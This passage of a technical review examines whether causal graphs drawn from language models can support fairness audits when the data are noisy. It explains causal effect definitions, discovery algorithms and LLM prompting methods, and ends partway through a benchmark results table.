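# Can causal graphs drawn from language models support fairness audits when the data are noisy?

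## What a causal fairness audit asks, and why it needs a graph

A fairness audit examines a decision process, such as hiring, lending, setting pay or scoring people with a predictive model, to find out whether it disadvantages people because of a characteristic like sex, race or age, called the sensitive attribute. The simplest audits compare rates or averages between groups. A causal fairness audit also identifies the paths by which the attribute affects the outcome and estimates how much of the gap between groups is due to each. This requires a causal graph, a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. Auditors rarely have one. Some researchers now build one by asking a language model which variables cause which, but opinions differ on how far an audit can rely on such a graph, especially when the records contain errors.

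*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) starts from 2018 US census data in which men earned on average $14,000 a year more than women. This gap could have several causes. Employers may pay women less for the same work. Women and men may differ in schooling or occupation. The cause may also be something the dataset leaves out. Each would call for a different remedy and, under US law, a different claim. Disparate treatment concerns the use of sex itself in the decision, while disparate impact concerns a neutral-looking practice that harms one group and that business necessity does not justify.

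In the US Current Population Survey for 2015, the pay gap between men and women was 7.91 dollars an hour. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) attributes most of it to differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. Those differences may reflect discrimination in promotion or differences in wage bargaining. They may also reflect work experience, which the data do not include.

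### A gap in rates fits opposite explanations

Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with two hypothetical admissions offices, based on a well-known dispute over the University of California, Berkeley. At both, half the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments. One office ignores sex and admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants. The other ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. In both cases, the admission rate for men is 14 percentage points higher than for women, so a court that saw only this gap could not tell which office directly discriminated by sex.

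Breaking the figures down by department would distinguish these two offices. In the real case, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reports that Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 34% of women in 1973, but at roughly equal rates within departments. Breaking figures down is not safe as a general rule, though, because comparing men and women within a department removes any part of the gap that comes from their choice of department. That is appropriate when the question is about the admissions office, but not when it is about everything that kept women out of the university.

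### Structural equations and the do-operation

A causal graph is shorthand for a set of structural equations, one per variable. Each gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors outside the model. For pay, with A for sex, S for schooling, O for occupation and Y for pay, a plausible set is:

S = f(A, U₁)

O = g(A, S, U₂)

Y = h(A, S, O, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything else. The graph shows only which inputs each variable has, with arrows from A to S and O, from S to O, and from all three into Y. It omits the form of the functions, so an arrow means only that an influence is possible. The missing arrows are the graph's real assumptions, because each one rules out an influence.

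The do-operation models an outside intervention on A by replacing the equation for A with a constant, a, and leaving every other equation unchanged. The resulting probability, P(Y | do(A = a)), generally differs from the conditional probability P(Y | A = a), which describes only the people who happen to have A = a.

Makhlouf and colleagues show the difference with an imaginary system that decides which teachers to fire. The suspicion is that it penalises teachers who start the year with a weak class. Teachers with weak classes and teachers with strong ones lose their jobs at the same rate, 5.8%, which looks fair. But the school's location affects both the level of the class and the firing decision. In high-income areas only a fifth of classes are weak, and a teacher there who has one faces a 25% chance of dismissal. Such teachers are few, so they barely move the overall rate. Half of all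 schools are in each kind of area, and weighting the two areas equally gives:

P(fired | do(weak class)) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.13

P(fired | do(strong class)) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.0675 × 0.5 ≈ 0.044

The bias was present even though the uncorrected figure was 5.8% for both groups. This correction is right only because location is a confounder, a common cause of class level and firing. If the arrow ran from class level to location instead, the uncorrected figure would be right for both groups, even with the same data.

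### Total, direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have if A took the value a, and W for the mediators, the variables that the sensitive attribute affects and that in turn affect the outcome. Here they are schooling and occupation. W(a) is then the schooling and occupation the person would have under A = a, and Y(a₁, W(a₀)) is the outcome under a₁ with the mediators as they would have been under a₀. Taking a₀ as male and a₁ as female, and E as the average over the population, the three basic quantities are:

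Total effect = E[Y(a₁)] − E[Y(a₀)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(a₁, W(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(a₀, W(a₁))] − E[Y(a₀)]

The natural direct effect is the change in pay if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women, while the men kept their schooling and occupations. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented at a conference in 2001, ties it to a US court's test for employment discrimination, which depends on what the employer would have done if the employee's race or sex had been different "and everything else had been the same". A controlled direct effect fixes the mediators at one value for everybody. The two effects can differ. For example, if a firm underpays women only in senior posts and all its men hold junior ones, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect for senior posts is not.

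With the definitions above, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, they are guaranteed to add up only if the indirect effect holds the attribute at a₁, as E[Y(a₁, W(a₁))] − E[Y(a₁, W(a₀))]. The two versions of the indirect effect differ whenever the attribute and the mediators interact, for instance when a degree raises men's pay more than women's. An audit that reports an indirect effect should therefore state which definition it uses.

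A path-specific effect isolates a single route. The effect of sex on pay through occupation alone, leaving out occupational differences that come from schooling, is

E[Y(a₀, S(a₀), O(a₁, S(a₀)))] − E[Y(a₀)].

Only occupation changes when sex is changed, and schooling stays the same. Audits need this detail because people judge causal routes differently. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) treats a direct effect as always unfair. It treats an indirect effect as unfair if it runs through a "redlining" variable, a stand-in for the sensitive attribute, and as acceptable if it runs through an "explaining" variable. Deciding which variables belong to which class is a moral and legal judgement that no graph can supply.

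All these quantities are averages, so opposite effects in different groups can cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a younger woman than a younger man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the natural direct effect is zero, even though sex influences every decision. Given the graph, a zero effect is therefore much weaker evidence against a direct route than a nonzero effect is for one.

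### Counterfactual fairness

Some criteria apply to individuals. The best known comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with a given record and sensitive attribute a, and for every other value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | record) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | record) for all y.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. Abduction infers from the record what the person's background factors probably were. Action replaces the equation for the sensitive attribute with the constant a′. Prediction then solves the altered equations using the inferred background factors.

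Their example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also buy red cars more often, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges that group, even though it does not use race. In a linear version of the model, a regression on both colour and race is fair, so deleting race, the sensitive attribute, introduces the unfairness. Kusner and colleagues also prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from the attribute to them.

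Plečko and Bareinboim raise two objections that matter for auditing. First, the criterion concerns the total effect on each person, so effects along different routes can cancel out. In their salary example, women perform better than men, but a biased executive adds a bonus for being male that exactly offsets the difference for every individual. The company meets the criterion even though women get no reward for better work. Second, when there are mediators, the data and graph together do not determine whether an existing decision process meets the criterion, so the auditor would need the equations themselves. This is a bigger problem for audits than for design, because someone building a new predictor can use the non-descendant rule, which requires only the graph.

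Researchers also disagree about whether the criterion adds anything. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm gives equal rates of positive decisions across groups, and that a trivial modification makes any equal-rates algorithm counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence and stresses that a counterfactually fair predictor takes into account all of an applicant's counterfactual scenarios, not just the observed one. If Rosenblatt is right, an audit that uses only this criterion gains little over comparing rates, which is a reason to examine causal routes instead.

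### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among dozens of variables is laborious. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose the standard fairness model, a template with four slots: the sensitive attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. In their census example age, race and nationality go into Z, while family status, education and work information go into W. They prove that arrows within Z or within W make no difference to the overall direct and indirect effects. If no hidden common cause links the slots, all the effects follow from observed frequencies:

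Total effect = Σ_z [E(Y | a₁, z) − E(Y | a₀, z)] P(z)

Natural direct effect = Σ_z,w [E(Y | a₁, z, w) − E(Y | a₀, z, w)] P(w | a₀, z) P(z)

Natural indirect effect = Σ_z,w E(Y | a₀, z, w) [P(w | a₁, z) − P(w | a₀, z)] P(z)

Plečko and Bareinboim break down the 14,000-dollar gap using variants of these measures specific to women. They obtain a direct effect of 9,980 dollars (give or take 1,049) and an indirect effect of 5,126 dollars (give or take 778). A smaller part, about 1,700 dollars in size, comes from the association of sex with age, race and nationality. The printed components do not sum exactly to the gap, but the direct effect is clearly the largest.

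The template saves work, but it concentrates the risk of error in how variables are sorted into confounders and mediators. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, run the formulas on Adult, a widely used US census dataset on income. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, the direct effect accounts for about 16 of the 19 percentage points by which women are more likely to have a low income. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the total effect is half a point out of 17. Both choices can be challenged. Plečko and Bareinboim's census analysis treats education as a mediator. The relationship variable has values such as husband and wife, so treating it as a confounder attributes most of the gap to a variable that nearly encodes sex.

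### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows from the data. The oldest family does this by testing for independence. The appendix to *Causal Discovery for Fairness* describes one member, the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when the pair turns out to be independent given some set of neighbours. PC then looks for colliders, which are variables that two arrows point into. If X and Y are each linked to C but not to each other, and the set that made them independent did not include C, then C is a collider. A few further rules direct other links to avoid cycles and new colliders. PC assumes that the tests are reliable, that every independence in the data reflects the graph and not a chance cancellation, and that no hidden variable causes two observed ones. FCI, an extension of PC, drops the last assumption,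 but its output is less definite and includes marks that leave open whether a link is an arrow, a hidden common cause or both.

GES uses a score instead of tests, usually the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. It starts from a graph with no links and adds the link that raises the score most, one at a time, until no addition helps. It then removes links in the same way. GES finds the best-scoring answer if the data match its statistical model, but it can stop at the wrong one if the model is poor or the sample is small.

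NOTEARS and DAGMA turn the search into continuous optimisation. They put the strengths of all possible arrows among d variables into a matrix B, then minimise prediction error plus a penalty on the number or size of arrows. To rule out cycles, they require a smooth function of B to equal zero, which happens exactly when the graph has none. For NOTEARS that function is tr(exp(B ∘ B)) − d, where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. DAGMA uses a log-determinant, which is faster to compute. Both return a single graph with every arrow directed, which makes the output look more certain than it may be. The directions can be trusted only under further assumptions, such as linear equations with equal noise in every variable. In the usual least-squares version, changing the units of a variable can reverse an arrow.

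Independence tests and most scores cannot always determine which way an arrow points, however much data they have. Suppose schooling affects pay only through occupation (S → O → Y). Schooling and pay are then correlated, but independent among people in the same occupation. The graphs Y → O → S and S ← O → Y imply the same pattern. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and observational data alone often cannot narrow the choice within it. Binkytė and colleagues generated 100,000 records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES all directed four arrows correctly and left three undirected, and more records would not have changed this. LiNGAM, an algorithm that uses asymmetries in linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, failed on these Gaussian data but recovered the whole graph when the noise was uniform.

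Background knowledge can direct some of the remaining edges. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to sort variables into definite, possible and definite non-descendants of the sensitive attribute when some edges remain undirected. It also shows that if nothing causes the sensitive attribute, one can achieve counterfactual fairness as though the full graph were available. Assuming that nothing causes the sensitive attribute can lead to errors even when that attribute is sex. Plečko and Bareinboim's tests show that sex and age are associated in the Adult data, presumably because of who entered the sample, since being female does not change one's age. If an algorithm must assume that nothing causes sex, it could only draw a direct link between the two as sex → age, which would make age a mediator. Zuo and colleagues assume that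 there is no selection bias and that there are no hidden common causes, which an auditor working with real records usually cannot assume.

### Explaining a gap and predicting a change

Auditors want a graph that makes an audit explainable and intervenable. An explainable audit identifies the routes by which the attribute affects the outcome and estimates the size of each effect. This requires the right variables, with arrows in the right direction along those routes. An intervenable audit predicts what would happen if someone changed part of the process. Pearl's example is a ban on asking applicants about their sex when employers have no other way to infer it. Any difference that remained would be the indirect effect, so an estimate of that effect from data gathered before the ban predicts the gap after it. For this prediction to hold, the arrows must be right and every other equation must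 stay the same. If employers respond to the ban by giving more weight to unbroken careers, the prediction will be wrong even if the graph was right.

A causal fairness audit also needs an action that somebody could take, which makes the idea of an effect of sex awkward. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that asking how a model would treat the same person with a different race or gender requires first choosing which counterfactual worlds to compare and what makes one of them close to ours. Plečko and Bareinboim concede that nobody intends to set such attributes by intervention, but hold that doing so formally still separates one causal path from another. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), a study of the gender pay gap in western Germany, offers a way around the problem by considering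 interventions on mediators. One of its approaches leaves readers to decide whether causal effects of gender are meaningful. An employer can change promotion rules but not anyone's sex, so asking about mediators is probably more useful to them.

The optimistic answer is that a language model's graph can do these jobs, because text about schooling, work and pay contains the background knowledge that independence tests lack, and a model can supply it without using the noisy records. The sceptical answer is that it can't, because general knowledge about societies is not evidence about how this employer sets pay. The conditional answer is to treat the graph as one candidate among several and keep only the findings that hold under all of them. Binkytė and colleagues did something similar with graphs learned from data. Where an algorithm left arrows undirected, they computed the effects under every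 admissible direction and reported the range. In the Adult data, the total effect of sex on income was positive in every case, but the part running through age and marital status ranged from about zero to substantial. An auditor following the conditional answer would report the total effect and make no claim about the part running through age and marital status.

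## How a causal graph is obtained from a language model

To get a causal graph from a language model, an auditor usually supplies the names of the variables, a short description of each, and a line or two about the domain. Methods differ in whether they ask for one pair of variables at a time, all the effects of one variable, a whole graph, or a sorting of the variables into roles. They also differ in whether they use the data records. This second difference matters more for an audit of noisy data, because errors in the records can distort the graph only where a method uses those records.

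### One pair at a time

Early methods query a language model about two variables at a time. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kıcıman and colleagues extended this approach to whole graphs in 2023, and it includes the prompt. The prompt describes variables A and B and offers three answers: changing A causes a change in B, changing B causes a change in A, or there is no causal relationship. Either of the first two answers adds an arrow to the graph, and the third leaves the pair unconnected. A graph of n variables takes n(n − 1)/2 requests, so four variables such as sex, schooling, occupation and pay take six, and the 15 variables of the Adult data take 105. Kıcıman and colleagues used graphs of at most 12 variables.

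The wording of the question causes more trouble than the cost of querying the model. Suppose sex affects schooling, schooling affects pay, and employers pay equally schooled men and women the same. A model asked whether changing sex would change pay would be correct to say yes, but that answer would add a false direct arrow from sex to pay, which an auditor would read as direct discrimination. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) instead uses a prompt that asks whether one variable has a high likelihood of "directly influencing" the other. The prompt also lists all the variables, which is necessary because whether an influence is direct depends on what else is in the graph. A fourth option, "do not know", separates ignorance from a judgement that no arrow exists.

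When a model judges each pair of variables separately, its answers can also form a cycle, such as A causes B, B causes C and C causes A. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tried including relevant earlier decisions in a pairwise prompt, but two of the five runs on a 20-variable graph still produced cycles.

### One variable at a time

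Jiralerspong and colleagues' own method uses a single request to get all the effects of one variable. The program first gives the model a description of every variable and prompts it to list those that no other variable affects. These go into a queue. The program then takes the first variable in the queue, shows the model the arrows accepted so far, and prompts it to select the variables that this one causes. The program drops any new arrow that would close a cycle and adds newly named variables to the end of the queue. This process, a breadth-first search, repeats until the queue is empty. Each variable comes up at most once, so n variables need at most n + 1 requests. All the requests are in one chat, which keeps the earlier answers in the model's context.

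In the pay example, the first answer would be sex. Expanding sex might give schooling, occupation and pay, and expanding schooling might give occupation and pay. Expanding the remaining variables would bring the total to five requests.

The drawback of this saving is that early answers restrict later ones. If the model lists working hours as an effect of occupation, the program will discard a later answer that hours affect occupation, even if there is good reason for it. A variable that the model lists neither as a starting point nor as an effect of another variable never enters the queue, so the program never prompts the model for that variable's effects. In one of Nagesh and colleagues' runs of this method, the model classified every variable as unaffected by the others and returned an empty graph.

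The search uses no data by default. Jiralerspong and colleagues optionally add the correlations between the current variable and the others to each prompt, hoping they will help where the model's knowledge is incomplete. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the arrows. The correlations lowered the score slightly, from 0.93 to 0.89, on an 8-variable medical graph called Asia. On Child, a 20-variable graph of heart disease in newborns, correlations from 10,000 records raised it from 0.46 to 0.63. However, correlations have no direction, and no rule sets how much weight the model gives them.

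### Letting the records choose the question

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, adapted the breadth-first method for fairness audits. Their program also begins by asking for the variables without causes. After that it returns to pairs, but asks first about the pairs that look most informative. For every pair not yet asked about, it computes

S(x, y) = w_stat · StatScore(x, y) + w_conf · LLMConf(x, y) + w_hist · HistScore(x, y)

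where

StatScore(x, y) = [MI(x, y) + PCorr(x, y)] / 2

LLMConf(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−confidence))

HistScore(x, y) = 1.5 / (1 + number of times asked)

MI (mutual information) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of their relationship. PCorr (partial correlation) measures the linear association that remains after controlling for other variables. Confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the words of its previous answer about the pair. The weights sum to one.

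The program picks the pair with the highest score and asks the model a question about it. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the full question as "Does X cause Y?" and allows only yes or no as an answer. If the model answers yes, the program adds the arrow, then removes it if it creates a cycle. The loop stops after a maximum number of rounds or when the highest remaining score falls below a threshold.

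The numbers in this example of one step are invented, but the weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are one of the sets that Zanna and Sano tried. LLMConf defaults to 0.5 when no confidence is available. The last row shows a pair that the program has already asked about once, with a confidence of 0.9.

| Question | MI | PCorr | StatScore | LLMConf | HistScore | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does occupation cause pay? | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.855 |
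| Does sex cause pay? | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.771 |
| Does sex cause schooling? | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.525 |

The program queries the language model on whether occupation causes pay. If the output is yes and no chain of arrows already runs from pay to occupation, the program adds an arrow from occupation to pay.

Under this formula, all pairs not yet asked about have the same history score and, without a previous answer, the same confidence score. Only the statistics therefore determine which new question comes next. They are also symmetric, so "Does pay cause occupation?" scores 0.855 as well. If the model would output yes to both questions, the one asked first determines the direction of the arrow, because the cycle check then blocks the reverse arrow.

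The threshold also has little effect. In the trials on data modelled on Adult, it was between 0.25 and 0.35, but the history term alone adds at least 0.45 to the score of any new pair. If the code follows the printed formulas, only the cap on rounds ends the loop. Zanna and Sano set that cap between 40 and 100, so more than half of the 210 possible "Does X cause Y?" questions about 15 variables go unasked.

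This makes missing arrows hard to interpret in an audit. The lack of an arrow from sex to pay may mean that the model's answer was no, or that the program never sent it the question. The records affect which questions the program sends, but not the model's answers. If errors in the recorded sex halved both statistics in the second row, the score would drop from 0.771 to about 0.761, and the question might fall below the cut-off. An auditor could prevent this by first asking the model about every possible arrow out of the sensitive attribute, which takes only 14 questions for 15 variables.

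Choosing the weights is harder to fix. Zanna and Sano ran 200 trials per dataset to find the settings with the best F1 score against the reference graph, the graph treated as true. After such a search, their method recovered both direct arrows into income that they had planted in the data, from sex and from race. An auditor has no reference graph to tune against. The search also takes 40 to 100 questions per trial. Zanna and Sano describe their method as needing fewer queries than breadth-first search, but they count each breadth-first expansion as a separate query for every possible effect. Breadth-first search needs at most 16 actual requests for the same 15 variables.

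### Asking for whole graphs

A model can also propose the full graph in one step. Roy, Devharish and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Causal-LLM*, with worked examples in the prompt. They argue that asking about pairs of variables misses dependencies across the graph and amplifies local errors. When variables lack meaningful descriptions, they use a separate method that learns from data.

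Nagesh and colleagues' method, GoT-CD, prompts a language model for several complete causal graphs and combines them. It is named after Graph-of-Thoughts, a prompting technique that generates several solutions, scores them and merges the best.

1. One request produces three independent answers, each a full list of arrows. The prompt contains a description of the domain, the variable names and descriptions, and a checklist: direct causes only, no cycles, and an arrow only where a clear mechanism supports it.
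2. A fixed formula scores each graph without involving the model. A graph gets 1 point per arrow, plus 3 if it has no cycles or minus 4 if it has. A graph with fewer than 0.5n arrows loses 0.1 for each arrow it falls short, and a graph with more than 2.5n loses 0.5 for each arrow in excess. The two best graphs go forward.
3. A second request shows the model these two graphs with their scores and asks it to merge them. The program deletes any arrow that neither graph contained, so the merger cannot invent one.
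4. A third request asks for a conservative edit. The model should remove arrows that are merely correlational, reversed or weakly justified, and may add a direct arrow that is missing. Arrows that none of the three original graphs contained get in only if they close no cycle.
5. The program turns the result into an acyclic graph. It ranks the arrows by how many of the three original graphs contained them, gives arrows that first appeared in the edit a priority of 0.25, and inserts them in that order, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Alphabetical order breaks ties.

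The scoring formula uses only the shape of a graph and gives larger graphs higher scores. With 11 variables, an acyclic graph of 18 arrows scores 21, while a graph of 27 arrows that contains a cycle scores 23. Even above the upper limit, each additional arrow adds 1 point and incurs a penalty of only 0.5. This ranking conflicts with the prompt, which calls for a sparse graph.

The editing step has the opposite effect, and it can damage an audit more. An instruction to delete weakly justified arrows can remove those leading from a sensitive attribute, because the mechanism behind them is often diffuse. In Nagesh and colleagues' case study on the effect of sex on a cognitive test, this step removed every arrow from sex in three of five runs.

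By default, GoT-CD gives no data to the model or the scoring formula. A hybrid mode uses the data in two places. It subtracts 0.01 times the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) from a graph's score, which rewards graphs that fit the data, and it adds the absolute correlation between two variables to the priority of the arrow between them. This correlation is the same in both directions, so it can help break a cycle among three or more variables but cannot be used to choose between X → Y and Y → X.

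### Sorting variables into a template

To use the standard fairness model, an auditor only has to sort the variables into its categories, which a language model can do. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses this sorting as one step in a system that removes chosen causal effects from generated text. The user names the sensitive attribute. The language model receives the other variable names in no particular order, along with one worked example, and returns the set of background variables that the attribute does not affect and a causal ordering of the rest, ending with the outcome.

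These two answers determine every arrow. The sensitive attribute and each background variable point to every variable in the ordering, and each variable in the ordering points to all later ones. Two-headed links, which stand for unobserved common causes, join the sensitive attribute to each background variable. In one case, the sensitive attribute is sex, the background variables are age group, race and region, and the ordering is education, weekly hours, employer type and salary. A single request then gives 22 arrows and three two-headed links.

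The template draws an arrow from the sensitive attribute to every variable in the ordering, so none of these arrows can be left out by oversight. The result then depends entirely on how the model sorts the variables into groups. Putting a variable in the wrong group moves its whole share of the gap to that group, as happened with the relationship variable in the Adult data. Models differ widely at this task. The share of graphs that matched the reference exactly ranged from 12% for Llama 3-8B to 85% for GPT-6 Astra.

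The model sorts the variables without seeing any records, and the records cannot change that sorting afterwards. Okanović and colleagues use population data only to estimate probabilities, and treat the graph as an explicit assumption that the user can review.

In FairMind, an auditing tool by Berarducci and colleagues, the language model has no influence on the graph. The user assigns each variable's role, and the tool estimates the probabilities for the effect formulas from the data. The language model only writes up the computed effects. Berarducci and colleagues suggest that later versions could use structure-learning algorithms to tell mediators from confounders.

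The number of requests for a single run differs a great deal between methods. The largest graph below describes neuropathic pain.

| Method | 15 variables | 20 variables | 221 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 105 | 190 | 24,310 |
| Breadth-first search, at most | 16 | 21 | 222 |
| Active scoring, range of caps tried | 40–100 | 10–50 | 200–500 |
| GoT-CD | 3 | 3 | 3 (untested) |
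| Roles in a template | 1 (untested) | 1 (untested) | 1 (untested) |

On the largest graph, 500 active-scoring questions cover only about 1% of the 48,620 possible arrows. GoT-CD's largest test had 20 variables, and the largest role-sorting case had eight. For an ordinary audit with one or two dozen variables, the number of questions a method needs is hardly a reason to choose it over another. Any questions saved would be more useful for repeating the run to see how much the graph changes.

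### Testing the draft against the records

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 treat the model's output as a draft and correct it using the records. They differ in what determines the final graph.

*CauScientist* (2026) uses data to check the changes a language model proposes to a causal graph. The program starts from whichever initial graph has the better Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the model proposes changes, and a verifier checks them. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier keeps a change only if it improves the BIC of the whole graph. This is a much stronger test of whether two variables should be linked than of the link's direction, because the usual forms of BIC give the same score to every graph in an equivalence class, and those graphs have the same links but can differ in direction.

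Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, treat the language model as an imperfect expert. They use variable names and descriptions to elicit constraints on the graph's structure from it, rather than a finished graph. They then combine these constraints with statistical evidence from the data, using a symbolic reasoning system that keeps the final graph consistent with the constraints it receives.

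Batool and colleagues' own method, LLM-CR, builds two graphs separately and then reconciles them. For the language model's graph, the model first writes a schema that marks variables as likely root causes, intermediates or outcomes and forbids certain directions, such as from clinical measurements to demographic variables. For every ordered pair, the model then judges several times whether the arrow is plausible, implausible or uncertain, and gives an explanation. A majority vote produces a provisional decision, which the model checks against the schema in a further request. It keeps the arrow only if it can name a mechanism specific to that pair. With five repeats per pair, 15 variables would take about 1,260 answers.

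On the data side, a standard discovery algorithm learns a graph from the records. Arrows that appear in both graphs go straight into the result. Each disputed arrow e gets a score:

S(e) = λ · BIC gain + β · HSIC gain + γ · LLM prior

The first term of the score is the improvement in BIC from adding the arrow. The second uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, to test whether the arrow explains anything that the existing causes do not. The third is based on how plausible the language model rated the arrow, and it has less weight when the model's repeated explanations differ in meaning. LLM-CR accepts a disputed arrow if its score is positive and adding it creates no cycle. If the arrow points in opposite directions in the two graphs, LLM-CR chooses the direction with the higher score. Finally, it reconsiders absent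 arrows to which the language model gave a probability of at least 0.7.

There are two reasons to be cautious about using LLM-CR in an audit. First, it scores only the arrows on which the two graphs disagree, so it can't detect an error they share. Both graphs can contain the same error if, for example, a stereotype in the model's training text matches a spurious correlation in the records. Second, whether it accepts an arrow depends on the other disputed arrows, because Batool and colleagues standardise each term of the score across all of them. If they do this in the usual way, by setting the average to zero, a positive score means only that an arrow did better than the average disputed arrow. Adding an unrelated variable to the dataset could then change whether LLM-CR accepts the arrow from sex to pay.

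Not everybody accepts that a model's opinion should count towards such a score. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the position in its title, which would rule out the third term. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) takes an intermediate position, using an expert's guesses, which may come from a language model, to guide a statistical algorithm without replacing its tests. The algorithm stays statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data it reaches the right answer even if the guesses are bad. With limited data, the guarantees cover only single steps, because a mistake in one step can affect later steps.

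This arrangement is probably the most attractive one for an auditor who distrusts the model, but it offers less to an auditor who distrusts the records. Consistency is a guarantee about what happens as the amount of data grows. If 5% of the entries for sex are wrong, a file ten times as large will usually have the same error rate.

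## The case for: language models find bias pathways that statistics miss

An auditor who distrusts the records needs another source of causal knowledge, and supporters of language models argue that variable names can provide it. Anyone who knows what "sex", "schooling" and "income" mean also knows that schooling usually comes before income and that neither changes a person's sex. A language model has learned from extensive writing about work, education and discrimination, so it may propose a path from sex to income that a noisy sample does not reveal.

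Nagesh and colleagues make the general argument that discovery algorithms lose power in small samples, while a language model adds knowledge of what the variables mean and how they typically relate. Zanna and Sano apply this idea to fairness. They leave open whether language models reason causally, and compare the models' answers to those of a human expert, which can be biased but are still useful when someone checks them against data. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* also treats language models as substitutes for scarce experts, but warns that they hallucinate, give contradictory answers and have biases of their own.

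The argument is most convincing for the direction of arrows, which independence tests often don't determine. A language model can tell from the names "sex" and "income" that any arrow between them runs from sex to income.

Variable names can also help when records are few. In a test by Nagesh and colleagues, GoT-CD, using only names and descriptions, averaged an F1 score of 0.69 over five runs on an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease. With 100 records, GES scored 0.65, and the three other data-driven algorithms scored between 0.31 and 0.52. On the 20-variable Child graph, GoT-CD did worse than PC, averaging 0.30 against 0.38. Roy and colleagues report a 25% gain in precision in fairness-sensitive areas such as legal decisions, but they credit it to the version of their method that learns from data without variable descriptions, so it is not evidence about names.

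### The Adult-based benchmark

The most direct evidence on fairness comes from a benchmark by Zanna and Sano, published in March 2026 at the AI conference AAAI. Nobody knows the true causal graph behind a real fairness dataset, so they wrote their own graph. It has the 15 variables of the Adult data and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income. It also has 25 indirect paths to income: 14 from sex, eight from race and three from age. They generated four datasets from this graph with different random seeds, adding errors and a hidden common cause. The language model was a January 2024 version of GPT-4. "Active scoring" in the table is their own method.

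| Method | Arrows drawn | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active scoring | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | 0.585 |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | 0.473 |
| Pairwise questions | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | 0.470 |
| Breadth-first search | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | 0.456 |
| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | 0.382 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.039 |

Active scoring has the best F1 because it drew only about four false arrows, compared with about 28 for GES. It found 13 of the 28 true arrows, fewer than the roughly 16 that GES found. The two other prompting methods found many more true arrows than GES, but two-thirds of the arrows they drew were false.

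The results for the direct arrows fit the supporters' argument better. All three prompting methods drew the arrows from sex and race to income, and none of the four data-driven algorithms drew either. Only active scoring drew exactly the right set, because pairwise questions and breadth-first search also added a false arrow from age to income.

### Caution or missed bias

The extended version of the paper also gives the size of the effects that Zanna and Sano estimated from each graph, summed over sex, race and age. The path counts include every indirect path in a method's graph, even those missing from the reference graph.

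| Graph | Direct arrows | Indirect paths | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | C_bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 25 | 0.623 | 4.272 | 4.894 | 28.5 |
| Active scoring | 2 | 3 | 0.519 | 0.247 | 0.766 | 4.6 |
| Breadth-first search | 3 | 44 | 0.519 | 2.930 | 3.447 | 20.7 |
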